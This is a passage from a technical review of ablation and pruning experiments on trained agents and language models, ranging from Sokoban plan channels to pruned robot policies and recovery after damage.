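Meyes and colleagues were surprised that very similar states could produce very different activations, and they suggest that the network's response to a state may depend on when it occurs. Timing can't have this effect in a network without memory, because the same observation always produces the same activations. More likely, the states differed in something less visible, such as the speed of the pole.

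### A Sokoban agent that stores its plan

A stronger design starts with a specific claim about what certain units do, based on evidence other than ablation, and then disables those units to see what happens. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player has to plan ahead because boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

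The agent's network has a memory of 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. Each channel is a grid that matches the board, with one activation per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and concluded that 59, which they call path channels, store the agent's plan. For example, a high activation on one square of a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. The other 37 include channels that mark the next action or the position of the targets, and 21 whose role the researchers could not identify.

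If this description is right, the agent should suffer most when it loses the information stored in the path channels. Simply holding them at zero would be a poor test, because the network also uses these channels in its calculations for the current move. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore cleared only their memory:

1. They set the channel's stored value from the previous step to zero.
2. They let the network recompute the channel from the previous observation, with the other channels working normally.
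3. They gave the network this recomputed value in place of the stored one.

The channel then has activations much like those it had in training, but it can't carry a plan over several moves. This disrupts the network much less than switching the channel off throughout. In a more disruptive test, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's entire hidden state with its average at the start of every step, and the agent solved no levels. Replacing any of three internal signals that update the memory had the same result. If every ablation stops the agent from solving any levels, comparing them can't show which parts have which role.

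The table shows how much the solve rate fell on levels of medium difficulty when they cleared the memory of different channels.

| Channels cleared | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| A random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The second row controls for the number of channels cleared, since there are more path channels than other channels. Clearing 37 path channels still reduced performance about four times as much as clearing 37 other channels. The 10.5% loss from clearing the other channels shows that they also store something useful.

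Within the path channels, the loss was closer to proportional to the number of channels cleared. Clearing 37 of the 59 caused a 41.3% loss, compared with the 36.1% expected if each channel mattered equally and the losses added up. Clearing the remaining 22 added another 16.3 percentage points. This resembles mass action within a group of units that have a specific role, but two levels of damage are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

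Although the two groups have the same number of channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the non-path channels as mainly holding short-term information. Erasing the older contents of those channels should therefore do little harm, whatever the path channels contain. The ablation shows that the agent needs long-lasting information in the path channels, but other evidence is needed to show that this information is a plan.

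The best evidence comes from changing the plan instead of erasing it. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels to represent a different move and checked whether the agent made it. Across 10,000 moves, it did so 88.1% of the time when they edited both the box and agent movement channels, 86.3% with the box channels alone, and 53.2% with the agent channels alone. They attribute the last result to the agent channels mattering only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

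The researchers also found that some of the network's weights build a plan by extending a route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls produce negative activations that spread back along a route and erase it. In one level, forcing these activations to be positive made the agent plan a route through a wall. In another level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both plans active, because the stronger one could no longer suppress the weaker. Each test checked a prediction of a specific mistake, which is less likely to be right by luck than a prediction of a lower score.

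The same description also predicted an improvement in the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent could maintain longer routes and solved a 40-by-40 level. The ablation percentages come from a single trained network, but the researchers report finding the same kinds of channels and connections in four others.

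### Separate memories for facts and habits

In *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021) also defined two groups of units before disabling them. Their agent performs a simplified version of a test for monkeys. In each trial, it must look at a cross, then choose between two objects, one of which gives a reward. After six trials it gets a new pair, but old pairs sometimes come back. The agent saves its memory at the end of each episode and retrieves it when a pair returns, so it can choose correctly on the first trial.

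The memory has 256 units. Each has a gate with a value between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the retrieved memory enters the unit:

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde c_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} + r_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the current memory, $\tilde c_t$ is new information, $m_t$ is the retrieved memory and $r_t$ contains the gates. The factors $i_t$ and $f_t$ control how much new and recent information the unit keeps, and $\odot$ means multiplying unit by unit. After training, about 25% of the gates were almost fully open (0.9 or more) and about 30% were almost closed (below 0.1). AlKhamissi and colleagues call units with open gates episodic, because they carry facts about a particular pair, and those with closed gates abstract, because their knowledge applies to every pair.

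They then set growing numbers of units to zero, starting from either end of this range.

| Units disabled first | Steps needed to look at the cross | First choice with a familiar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Little change until almost all units were gone | Steep early drop, about 30% with the most open gates disabled |
| Abstract | Rose as more units were disabled | Smooth decline |

Removing episodic units harms only one of the two behaviours, but removing abstract units harms both. This may be because the behaviours aren't independent, since the objects appear only after the agent has looked at the cross. The curves are also hard to compare at the same gate value, because at 0.9 one shows the effect of disabling about a quarter of the units and the other shows the effect of disabling the remaining three quarters. Plotting both against the number of disabled units would show whether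 the two groups have opposite effects on the two behaviours.

Part of the result follows from how AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the groups. The retrieved memory enters mainly through the open gates, so disabling those units almost has to impair the first choice with a familiar pair. It is more informative that the agent could still find the cross without them. But AlKhamissi and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen units, so it is unclear whether the agent could also find the cross after losing a random quarter of the memory. The results average over the best 30 of 50 trained agents, so they depend less on a single training run than the Sokoban agent's results do.

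### Value neurons in a language model

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for units that represent how likely a language model is to answer correctly. A unit here is one of the numbers in the shared total that the model's layers read and add to. Xu and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict success from the activations in one layer. They then ranked that layer's units by the size of the probe's weights and called the highest-ranked ones value neurons.

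One experiment tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model needs certain units by setting 1% of the units in one layer to zero and giving the model 500 mathematics problems. The experiment repeated this for layers 2 to 5, one layer at a time.

| Units set to zero | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | – |
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| Random units | 74.6% | 73.4% |
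| Units that a similar probe used to predict the next token | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| Units ranked highest by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% | 48.2% |

The comparison with the other probe shows that units don't become critical merely because a probe relies on them. Large activations are another possible explanation, since a few units with extreme values can be essential to a language model whatever they represent. In layer 2, accuracy was 76.0% after disabling units with massive activations, 65.8% after the most harmful of three further controls, and 37.0% after disabling the value neurons. Xu and colleagues still list large activations as a possible confound, along with the question of whether probes trained on different answers would select the same units, and they call the evidence preliminary.

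The paper also claims that the value neurons are specific to reasoning. Disabling those in layer 2 reduced accuracy by 38.2 and 40.2 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems and by 16.0 points on science questions. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

This is only a single dissociation, and reasoning may simply be more fragile than recall. A model writes many more tokens to solve a mathematics problem than to recall a fact, so small errors have more chances to ruin the answer. Finding other units whose removal harms recall more than reasoning would rule out this explanation. A simpler check would be to damage the model in some unrelated way until it loses the same amount of accuracy in mathematics, then see whether recall remains largely intact.

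In a separate experiment, this time on a 14-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues compared disabling the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers with disabling 20% of units at random. They tracked the activity of one unit in layer 5 rather than the model's performance. This unit's activation normally peaks when the model makes unexpected progress and dips when it makes a mistake. Disabling random units hardly changed its activity, while disabling value neurons moved the peaks and dips. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that value neurons and units like this one belong to one system. But disabling value neurons might also disrupt the model in general, which would change many later units, and tracking one unit isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

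### Predicting the damage from the structure

The inference can also run the other way, from a network's structure to the damage that an ablation will do. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tried this with Pythia, a family of language models. They calculated how strongly each component (an attention head, a feed-forward layer or the model's input) feeds into later ones. If a component adds the vector $c$ to the shared total, and a later feed-forward layer multiplies its input by the matrix $W$, the strength of their connection is

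$$\text{score} = \lVert c\,W \rVert$$

A component that adds a large vector still has a low score if $W$ maps that vector close to zero. For attention heads, the score measures how much $c$ changes which positions the head attends to. The component's total influence on all later layers of one type is the sum of its scores for those layers. Predicting the damage this way requires the model's activations on real text as well as its weights.

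Chen and colleagues then removed each component's vector from the input of the later attention layers, or of the later feed-forward layers, and measured how much perplexity rose. In the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, they tested 156 components. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.86 for attention layers and 0.90 for feed-forward layers. The correlation was between 0.72 and 0.96 in all five models, the smallest of which has 160 million parameters.

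These high correlations may overstate how well the method works. Chen and colleagues picked five components per layer with widely spread scores, and components with similar scores would be harder to rank. Removing a larger vector should also do more damage in almost any network, so the length of $c$ alone would be a useful baseline. And they removed one component at a time, so the results don't show whether the scores would identify two components that can replace each other.

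A component can contribute a lot without being necessary for a task. In GPT-2-small, tracing the predicted name in the recipient-naming task back through the network assigned a large share of the credit to components in the first layer. But these components received almost as much credit on similar sentences in which no name repeats, where the task no longer applies. Components that earlier experiments had shown to be necessary lost much of their credit on those sentences. Similarly, comparing an agent's behaviour in situations that do and do not require a particular skill could help separate units that serve the skill from units that are always active.

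### The microprocessor objection

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the logic of such experiments on a system that people already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and removed one transistor at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the chip could still run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Some removals had no effect, some stopped every game, and some stopped only one.

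No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. Each helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and a game fails if it needs that operation in a way the damaged chip can't manage. The results include double dissociations, in which removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders. Someone who didn't know how the chip works might conclude from these results that it has separate transistors for each game.

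The same mistake is possible with a trained agent. Units whose loss ruins only the swing-up might respond to large angles, which hardly occur once the pole is upright. They would then also matter in any other task with large angles, even one without a swing-up. Double dissociations between tasks can't reveal this, because the experimenter uses them to describe the units only by the tasks chosen for the test.

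Removing units in combination partly solves this problem, because it can reveal units that replace one another, which single removals miss. But scoring those removals by game would still link transistors to games. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), which Kording co-wrote, therefore uses a more detailed measure than a final score. It extends Shapley analysis to calculate what each unit adds to the network's output at every moment.

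Their results also show why a unit's activity is an unreliable guide to its role. Suppose a network's output is $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$, which levels off near 1 or −1 for large positive or negative sums, and the first unit's activation $x_1$ is 2. If the second unit's activation is also 2, each contributes 0.50 to the output. If the second is −2, the first contributes 0.96, although its own activation hasn't changed. In a small recurrent network that predicted a chaotic signal, Fakhar and colleagues found a unit whose activation barely fluctuated but whose contribution was large. An analysis based on activity alone, like the correlations in the control agents, could easily have missed it.

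A hypothesis about what operation a part performs answers the objection more directly. If certain transistors add numbers, removing one should cause specific arithmetic errors in every program that uses it, and an experimenter can check for those errors without looking at which games stop working. The Sokoban experiments come close to this standard because they test for specific predicted errors, such as a route through a wall. The claim that one layer swings the pole up and the other controls the cart predicts only which scores will fall.

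## Damage to robot policies and language-model agents

The largest agents have billions of weights, and most of the evidence on how damage affects them comes from engineers trying to make them smaller. A robot often has to run its policy on an onboard computer with little memory, so engineers prune the network and check whether the robot can still do its tasks. If they don't retrain the network afterwards, its sparsity, the fraction of weights removed, is a measure of how severe the damage was.

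### How pruning chooses the weights

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Another common rule, Wanda, also considers how large a weight's input usually is. It gives the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over a sample of data. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. For example, a weight of 0.1 whose input has a size of 20 scores 2.0, and a weight of 0.3 whose input has a size of 2 scores 0.6. Magnitude pruning would remove the first of these weights before the second, and Wanda would do the reverse.

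Some pruning methods can set any of the weights to zero. Others follow a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights (50%) to zero so that some graphics processors can calculate faster. This pattern can remove large weights while keeping much smaller ones. For example, magnitude pruning has to remove the 0.7 from a group with the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, but keep the 0.04 in a group with 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

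Both rules should usually do less damage than random removal, but the pruning experiments described below had no random control, so they don't show how much less.

### Robot policies that stop working

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) pruned several of these models without retraining them, including OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm that handles objects, and NaVILA, which steers a legged robot through buildings. The table shows the results in simulation with 2:4 sparsity in nearly all layers.

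| Agent | Pruning rule | Successful episodes | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 85.2% | 33.4% |
| OpenVLA | Magnitude | 0% | 46.4% |
| OpenVLA | Wanda | 0% | 51.6% |
| NaVILA | None | 43% | 23% |
| NaVILA | Magnitude | 0% | 100% |
| NaVILA | Wanda | 0% | 46% |

The OpenVLA scores come from one of the four task suites in LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms. On the other three, Wanda pruning reduced success from 85.8% to 13.4%, from 77.0% to 0.8% and from 55.8% to 0%.

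Jabbour and colleagues contrast this with Llama-2-70B, a language model whose average accuracy on text benchmarks fell by only about 7% with magnitude pruning and 3% with Wanda at the same sparsity. But Llama-2-70B is about ten times the size of OpenVLA, whose language part was built from Llama-2-7B. A better comparison is Qwen2-VL-7B, a model of similar size that answers questions about images. They tested both 7B models with Wanda at several sparsities, pruning only the language part of OpenVLA and allowing zeroed weights in any position.

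| Share of weights removed | OpenVLA, successful episodes | Qwen2-VL-7B, score on questions about documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.2% | 93.9 |
| 30% | 80.8% | 93.4 |
| 50% | 31.8% | 88.2 |
| 70% | 1.2% | 21.3 |

As sparsity increases, the scores of the robot policy OpenVLA and of Qwen2-VL-7B both stay nearly flat at first and then drop steeply. If scores are interpolated linearly between the measured points, with zero as the minimum, OpenVLA falls to half its original score at about 46% sparsity and Qwen2-VL-7B at about 62%. This is why the robot policy seems fragile at 50% sparsity and the other model robust. The robot policy may fail earlier partly because its errors accumulate over an episode, while each question about a document is a separate test.

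The damage also depends heavily on which part of the network is pruned. NaVILA's image encoder, which processes the camera images, holds 5% of the model's weights, and the language part holds 94.5%. Pruning only the language part removed about 47% of all the weights and reduced success from 43% to 23%. Pruning only the image encoder removed about 2.5% of all the weights and reduced success to 3%, twice as large a drop. In OpenVLA, pruning the language part reduced success by 54.0 percentage points and pruning the image encoders reduced it by 27.8, but pruning the image encoders did nearly five times as much damage per weight removed.

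Pruned policies with equal success rates can differ greatly in safety. Jabbour and colleagues counted a robot-arm episode as unsafe if, for example, the arm hit something, a joint came too close to its limit, or an object moved faster than 1 metre per second. In navigation, they counted collisions. NaVILA never succeeded after either kind of pruning, but it collided in every episode with magnitude pruning and in fewer than half with Wanda. In the OpenVLA suite where success fell from 77.0% to 0.8%, the share of unsafe episodes rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

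The same kind of failure occurred on a real robot. A humanoid running another model, GR00T N1.7, put an apple in a bin in nine of ten trials when the model was intact. After magnitude pruning, the robot failed all ten trials, and nine of them were unsafe. Its arms twisted into unnatural poses and often hit the table or its own body.

### Does robot training make the weights more fragile?

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that training a language model to control a robot spreads important information more evenly through its weight matrices. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it amplifies each of a set of independent input patterns, called directions. If the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first direction has 97% of the total energy (the sum of the squared values), so damage to the other three changes the output little. If all four values are 5, each direction has a quarter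 of the energy, and damage to any of them changes the output more.

To compare layers, they plotted each layer's singular values from largest to smallest and divided the area under the curve by the number of values. A higher result means the energy is spread more evenly across the values. The result was 1.55 for OpenVLA's language part and 1.32 for the same layers of Llama-2 before robot training.

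They also ranked the layers by how much this measure had changed during robot training, then pruned 50 layers at a time. Success fell most when they pruned the 50 layers that had changed most, and least when they pruned the 50 that had changed least. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the layers that changed most may also contribute most to the computation specific to controlling the robot. If so, pruning them would hurt success however their energy was spread. Comparing layers that changed equally during training but differ in how evenly their energy is spread would help separate the two explanations.

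The image encoders also fit this explanation poorly. Their measure rose only from 0.84 to 0.92, so their energy is more concentrated than the language part's and changed less during training. Under this explanation, they should tolerate pruning better than the language part, but they were far more sensitive to it per weight removed.

Another test somewhat supports the idea that OpenVLA relies on many directions. Jabbour and colleagues replaced its weight matrices with approximations that kept only the strongest directions. The robot succeeded in 0.4% of episodes with 2,000 directions per matrix and in 21.0% with 2,500. They did not run the same test on Llama-2, so it is unclear whether robot training caused this reliance.

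### A policy that loses most of its language part

*SPAR* reports a very different result for π0.5, another vision-language-action model. Cutting the feed-forward layers in the language part to 10% of their width removed about 65% of that part's weights. Average success on the four LIBERO suites was 96.45%, compared with 96.80% for the intact model.

Before measuring that score, the researchers trained the network on demonstrations for 6,000 steps while it learned which units to keep. They then deleted the other units and trained the smaller network for another 24,000 steps. At 256 examples per step, the full 30,000 steps used about 7.7 million examples, counting repeats. They did not use reinforcement learning to reach this score. *SPAR* gives no score for the network immediately after the deletion, so the drop in score before retraining is unknown.

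Deleting the feed-forward units removed 45% of all the weights in π0.5, and pruning the language part removed roughly 45% of those in OpenVLA. Average success on the four suites stayed almost unchanged in π0.5 but fell from 76.0% to 28.6% in OpenVLA. The fraction of weights removed therefore predicts very little unless we also know which weights were removed and how much training followed. Retraining is probably the main reason for the difference, although π0.5 was also a better policy before the deletion, and it lost whole units instead of single weights.

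Only the OpenVLA result shows what a trained policy relied on. The retrained π0.5 shows that a much smaller network can learn the same tasks.

Even with retraining, the performance loss depended on what was removed. Narrowing the feed-forward layers removed 1.52 billion weights and lowered performance by 0.35 percentage points. Also reducing the hidden dimension (how many numbers each layer passes to the next) to 10% removed only another 0.73 billion weights but lowered performance by a further 11.9 points.

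The standard tests missed some of the damage. In *SPAR*, a policy that kept 90% of the hidden dimension and 10% of the feed-forward width succeeded 95.90% of the time on LIBERO, less than a percentage point below the intact model. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the camera angle, the wording of the instruction and the robot's starting position, the same policy scored 72.68%, more than 11 points below the intact model's 83.98%. On a real two-armed robot, a version with 20% of the feed-forward width and the full hidden dimension succeeded in 76 of 120 trials, compared with 85 for the intact model. With so few trials, this difference could be due to chance.

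### Language models that use tools and carry out plans

A language model can also act as an agent, for example by calling software tools or typing commands in a simulated world. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced ACBench, a set of tests of whether compressed models can still do this. They removed half the weights from several models without retraining them. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-7B after pruning with Wanda. The last row is the number of completed tasks, calculated from the success rates they report, and the other rows are scores out of 100.

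| Test | Intact | Zeros anywhere | 2:4 sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with short answers | 85.2 | 88.7 | 84.4 |
| Writing a plan for a task | 44 | 46 | 46 |
| Using tools | 70.0 | 62.3 | 53.1 |
| Knowledge questions, answered in one long response | 64.7 | 57.5 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics problems, answered in one long response | 61.3 | 35.0 | 2.2 |
| Multi-step tasks completed, out of 270 | 30 | 13 | 0 |

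Pruning hardly affected performance on the trivia questions, which are the closest of these tasks to an ordinary text benchmark. With 2:4 sparsity, the same model lost a quarter of its tool-use score and nearly all its ability to solve mathematics problems in a long response. It also completed none of the multi-step tasks, which included text adventures, planning puzzles and simulated science experiments. Testing the pruned model only on short answers would not have revealed these losses.

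Errors probably accumulate in long responses and multi-step tasks, but length can't be the whole explanation. The knowledge questions also required long responses, and the model kept 57% of its score on them, compared with 4% on the mathematics problems. Mathematical reasoning may be more sensitive to small errors, or it may depend more on the weights that Wanda removed.

The planning result may not hold for other models. Dong and colleagues conclude that most methods reduced planning scores by no more than 5%, but InternLM2.5-7B scored only between 12 and 35 after pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT, another method that uses sample data. The paper lists no planning score for the intact model, so it is unclear how much pruning contributed to these low scores.

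The pruning rule mattered as much as the task. When Dong and colleagues removed half of Qwen2.5-7B's weights by magnitude, with no restriction on where the zeros fell, its tool-use score dropped to 7.3, compared with 62.3 for Wanda. Magnitude pruning ignores the size of the inputs, so it may have cut small weights attached to the few very active units that some language models depend on. Model size also affected the result. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 77.5 to 50.5 with magnitude pruning, but only to 77.0 with SparseGPT.

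Some of the loss in tool use came from the required format. InternLM2.5-7B had to write plans both as ordinary text and in JSON, a strict format that software can read. After it was pruned with Wanda to 2:4 sparsity, its score for plans in ordinary text rose from 44.3 to 50.6, while its score for plans in JSON fell from 73.7 to 11.2. The pruned model could apparently still plan but could no longer write its plans in the required format, which is a serious failure for an agent that has to call tools.

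Format may also explain why Mistral-7B's overall tool-use score rose from 25.7 to 39.7 after pruning with SparseGPT. Its score on reviewing the result of a tool call rose from 1.8 to 77.8. If that test offers a few choices, guessing would score far higher than 1.8. The intact model probably could already answer many of the questions but didn't give its answers in the expected form.

Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, harmed Qwen2.5-7B much less than deleting half of its weights did, even though it saved more memory. The model completed 30 of the multi-step tasks when intact, and 27 and 28 with two 4-bit methods, which reduce the memory for the weights to about a quarter.

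### How much ability comes back

Two damaged agents with the same score may differ in how easily they can regain what they lost. Recovery can be expressed as a share of the loss:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}$$

If an agent falls from 80 to 20% success and returns to 50%, its recovery is 0.5.

Jabbour and colleagues repaired their robot policies without any training. For each pruned layer, they subtracted the pruned weights from the original ones, which leaves a matrix of everything that pruning removed. They kept only the $r$ strongest directions of this matrix and stored them as two small matrices, $A$ and $B$. The repaired layer then calculates

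$$h(x) = W_{\text{pruned}}\,x + A\,(B^\top x)$$

With $r = 500$, this correction is fairly large. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 2:4 sparsity removes 8.4 million of the roughly 16.8 million weights, and the correction adds back 4.1 million numbers, almost half as many as were removed. When Jabbour and colleagues chose the directions at random in a version with $r = 200$, the policy regained only about a tenth as much success as it did with the strongest directions.

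The table shows recovery with this correction and with the reinforcement learning that *SPAR* used on its smallest policy. WorldVLA is another model for robot arms. The OpenVLA and WorldVLA scores are averages over the four LIBERO suites. For the three models with the low-rank correction, the damaged scores were measured with only the language part pruned.

| Agent | Repair | Intact | Damaged | Repaired | Recovery |
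|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Low-rank correction | 76.0% | 28.6% | 51.3% | 48% |
| WorldVLA | Low-rank correction | 76.3% | 6.3% | 29.6% | 33% |
| NaVILA | Low-rank correction | 43% | 23% | 44% | 105% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO | Reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 73% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus | Reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 47.5% | 56.8% | 26% |

Jabbour and colleagues overstate the improvement with robot arms when they describe it as a rise from 3.6 to 40.4%. The 3.6% is the average for OpenVLA alone, with its image encoders pruned as well as its language part. The 40.4% is the average for OpenVLA and WorldVLA, apparently with only their language parts pruned. The matching average before the correction is 17.5%, so the correction still more than doubled the success rate. When they used the same amount of memory to leave some of the language layers unpruned instead, average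 success was only 16.8%.

The repaired NaVILA policy succeeded in one more scene than the intact policy, but the test had only 100 scenes, so its full recovery is not certain. After a larger correction, the humanoid with the apple went from no successes to six in ten trials, and its unsafe behaviour disappeared. The 95% interval for its success rate is 31 to 83%.

The low-rank correction restores a condensed copy of the weights that pruning removed, so it doesn't show whether a damaged network can adapt. Reinforcement learning tests this more directly. *SPAR* let the pruned policy practise in simulation and rewarded it only for completing a task. The training kept the damaged language part fixed and adjusted the part that produces the movements. The policy therefore improved because the undamaged movement part learned to work with the damaged language part.

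Extra training can also improve an intact agent, so a retrained damaged agent should be compared with an intact agent given the same training. Reinforcement learning raised the intact π0.5 from 96.8 to 97.7%. Measured against that higher score, the smallest policy recovered 68% of its loss instead of 73%. On LIBERO-Plus, the smallest policy regained only about a quarter of its loss, so much of what it relearned did not carry over to changed conditions.

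Recovery can also be measured by the amount of training it takes. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied how much training restores the original performance of a network with missing weights, a problem they call model completion. They wanted to know whether several parties could share control of a network by each holding some of its weights, which works only if each party would need a lot of training to rebuild the rest. They tested image classifiers and agents that play Atari games and navigate the 3D worlds of DeepMind Lab.

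They found that the difficulty of completion depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and location. Completion was also harder for the agents than for the classifiers. Someone rebuilding an agent has the environment but not the trained agent's experience in it, whereas the original training data is available for a classifier.

The training needed for recovery is easiest to interpret as a fraction of the training needed from scratch. If an agent originally took 800,000 steps to train and regains its return after 80,000, the fraction is 0.1, even if the damage had reduced its return to zero. Another agent with the same original training time might lose only a fifth of its return but need 400,000 steps to regain it, a fraction of 0.5, because what it lost takes longer to learn. For the pruned π0.5, calculating this fraction would require training a network of the same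 reduced size from scratch and counting the steps it needs to reach the same success rate.
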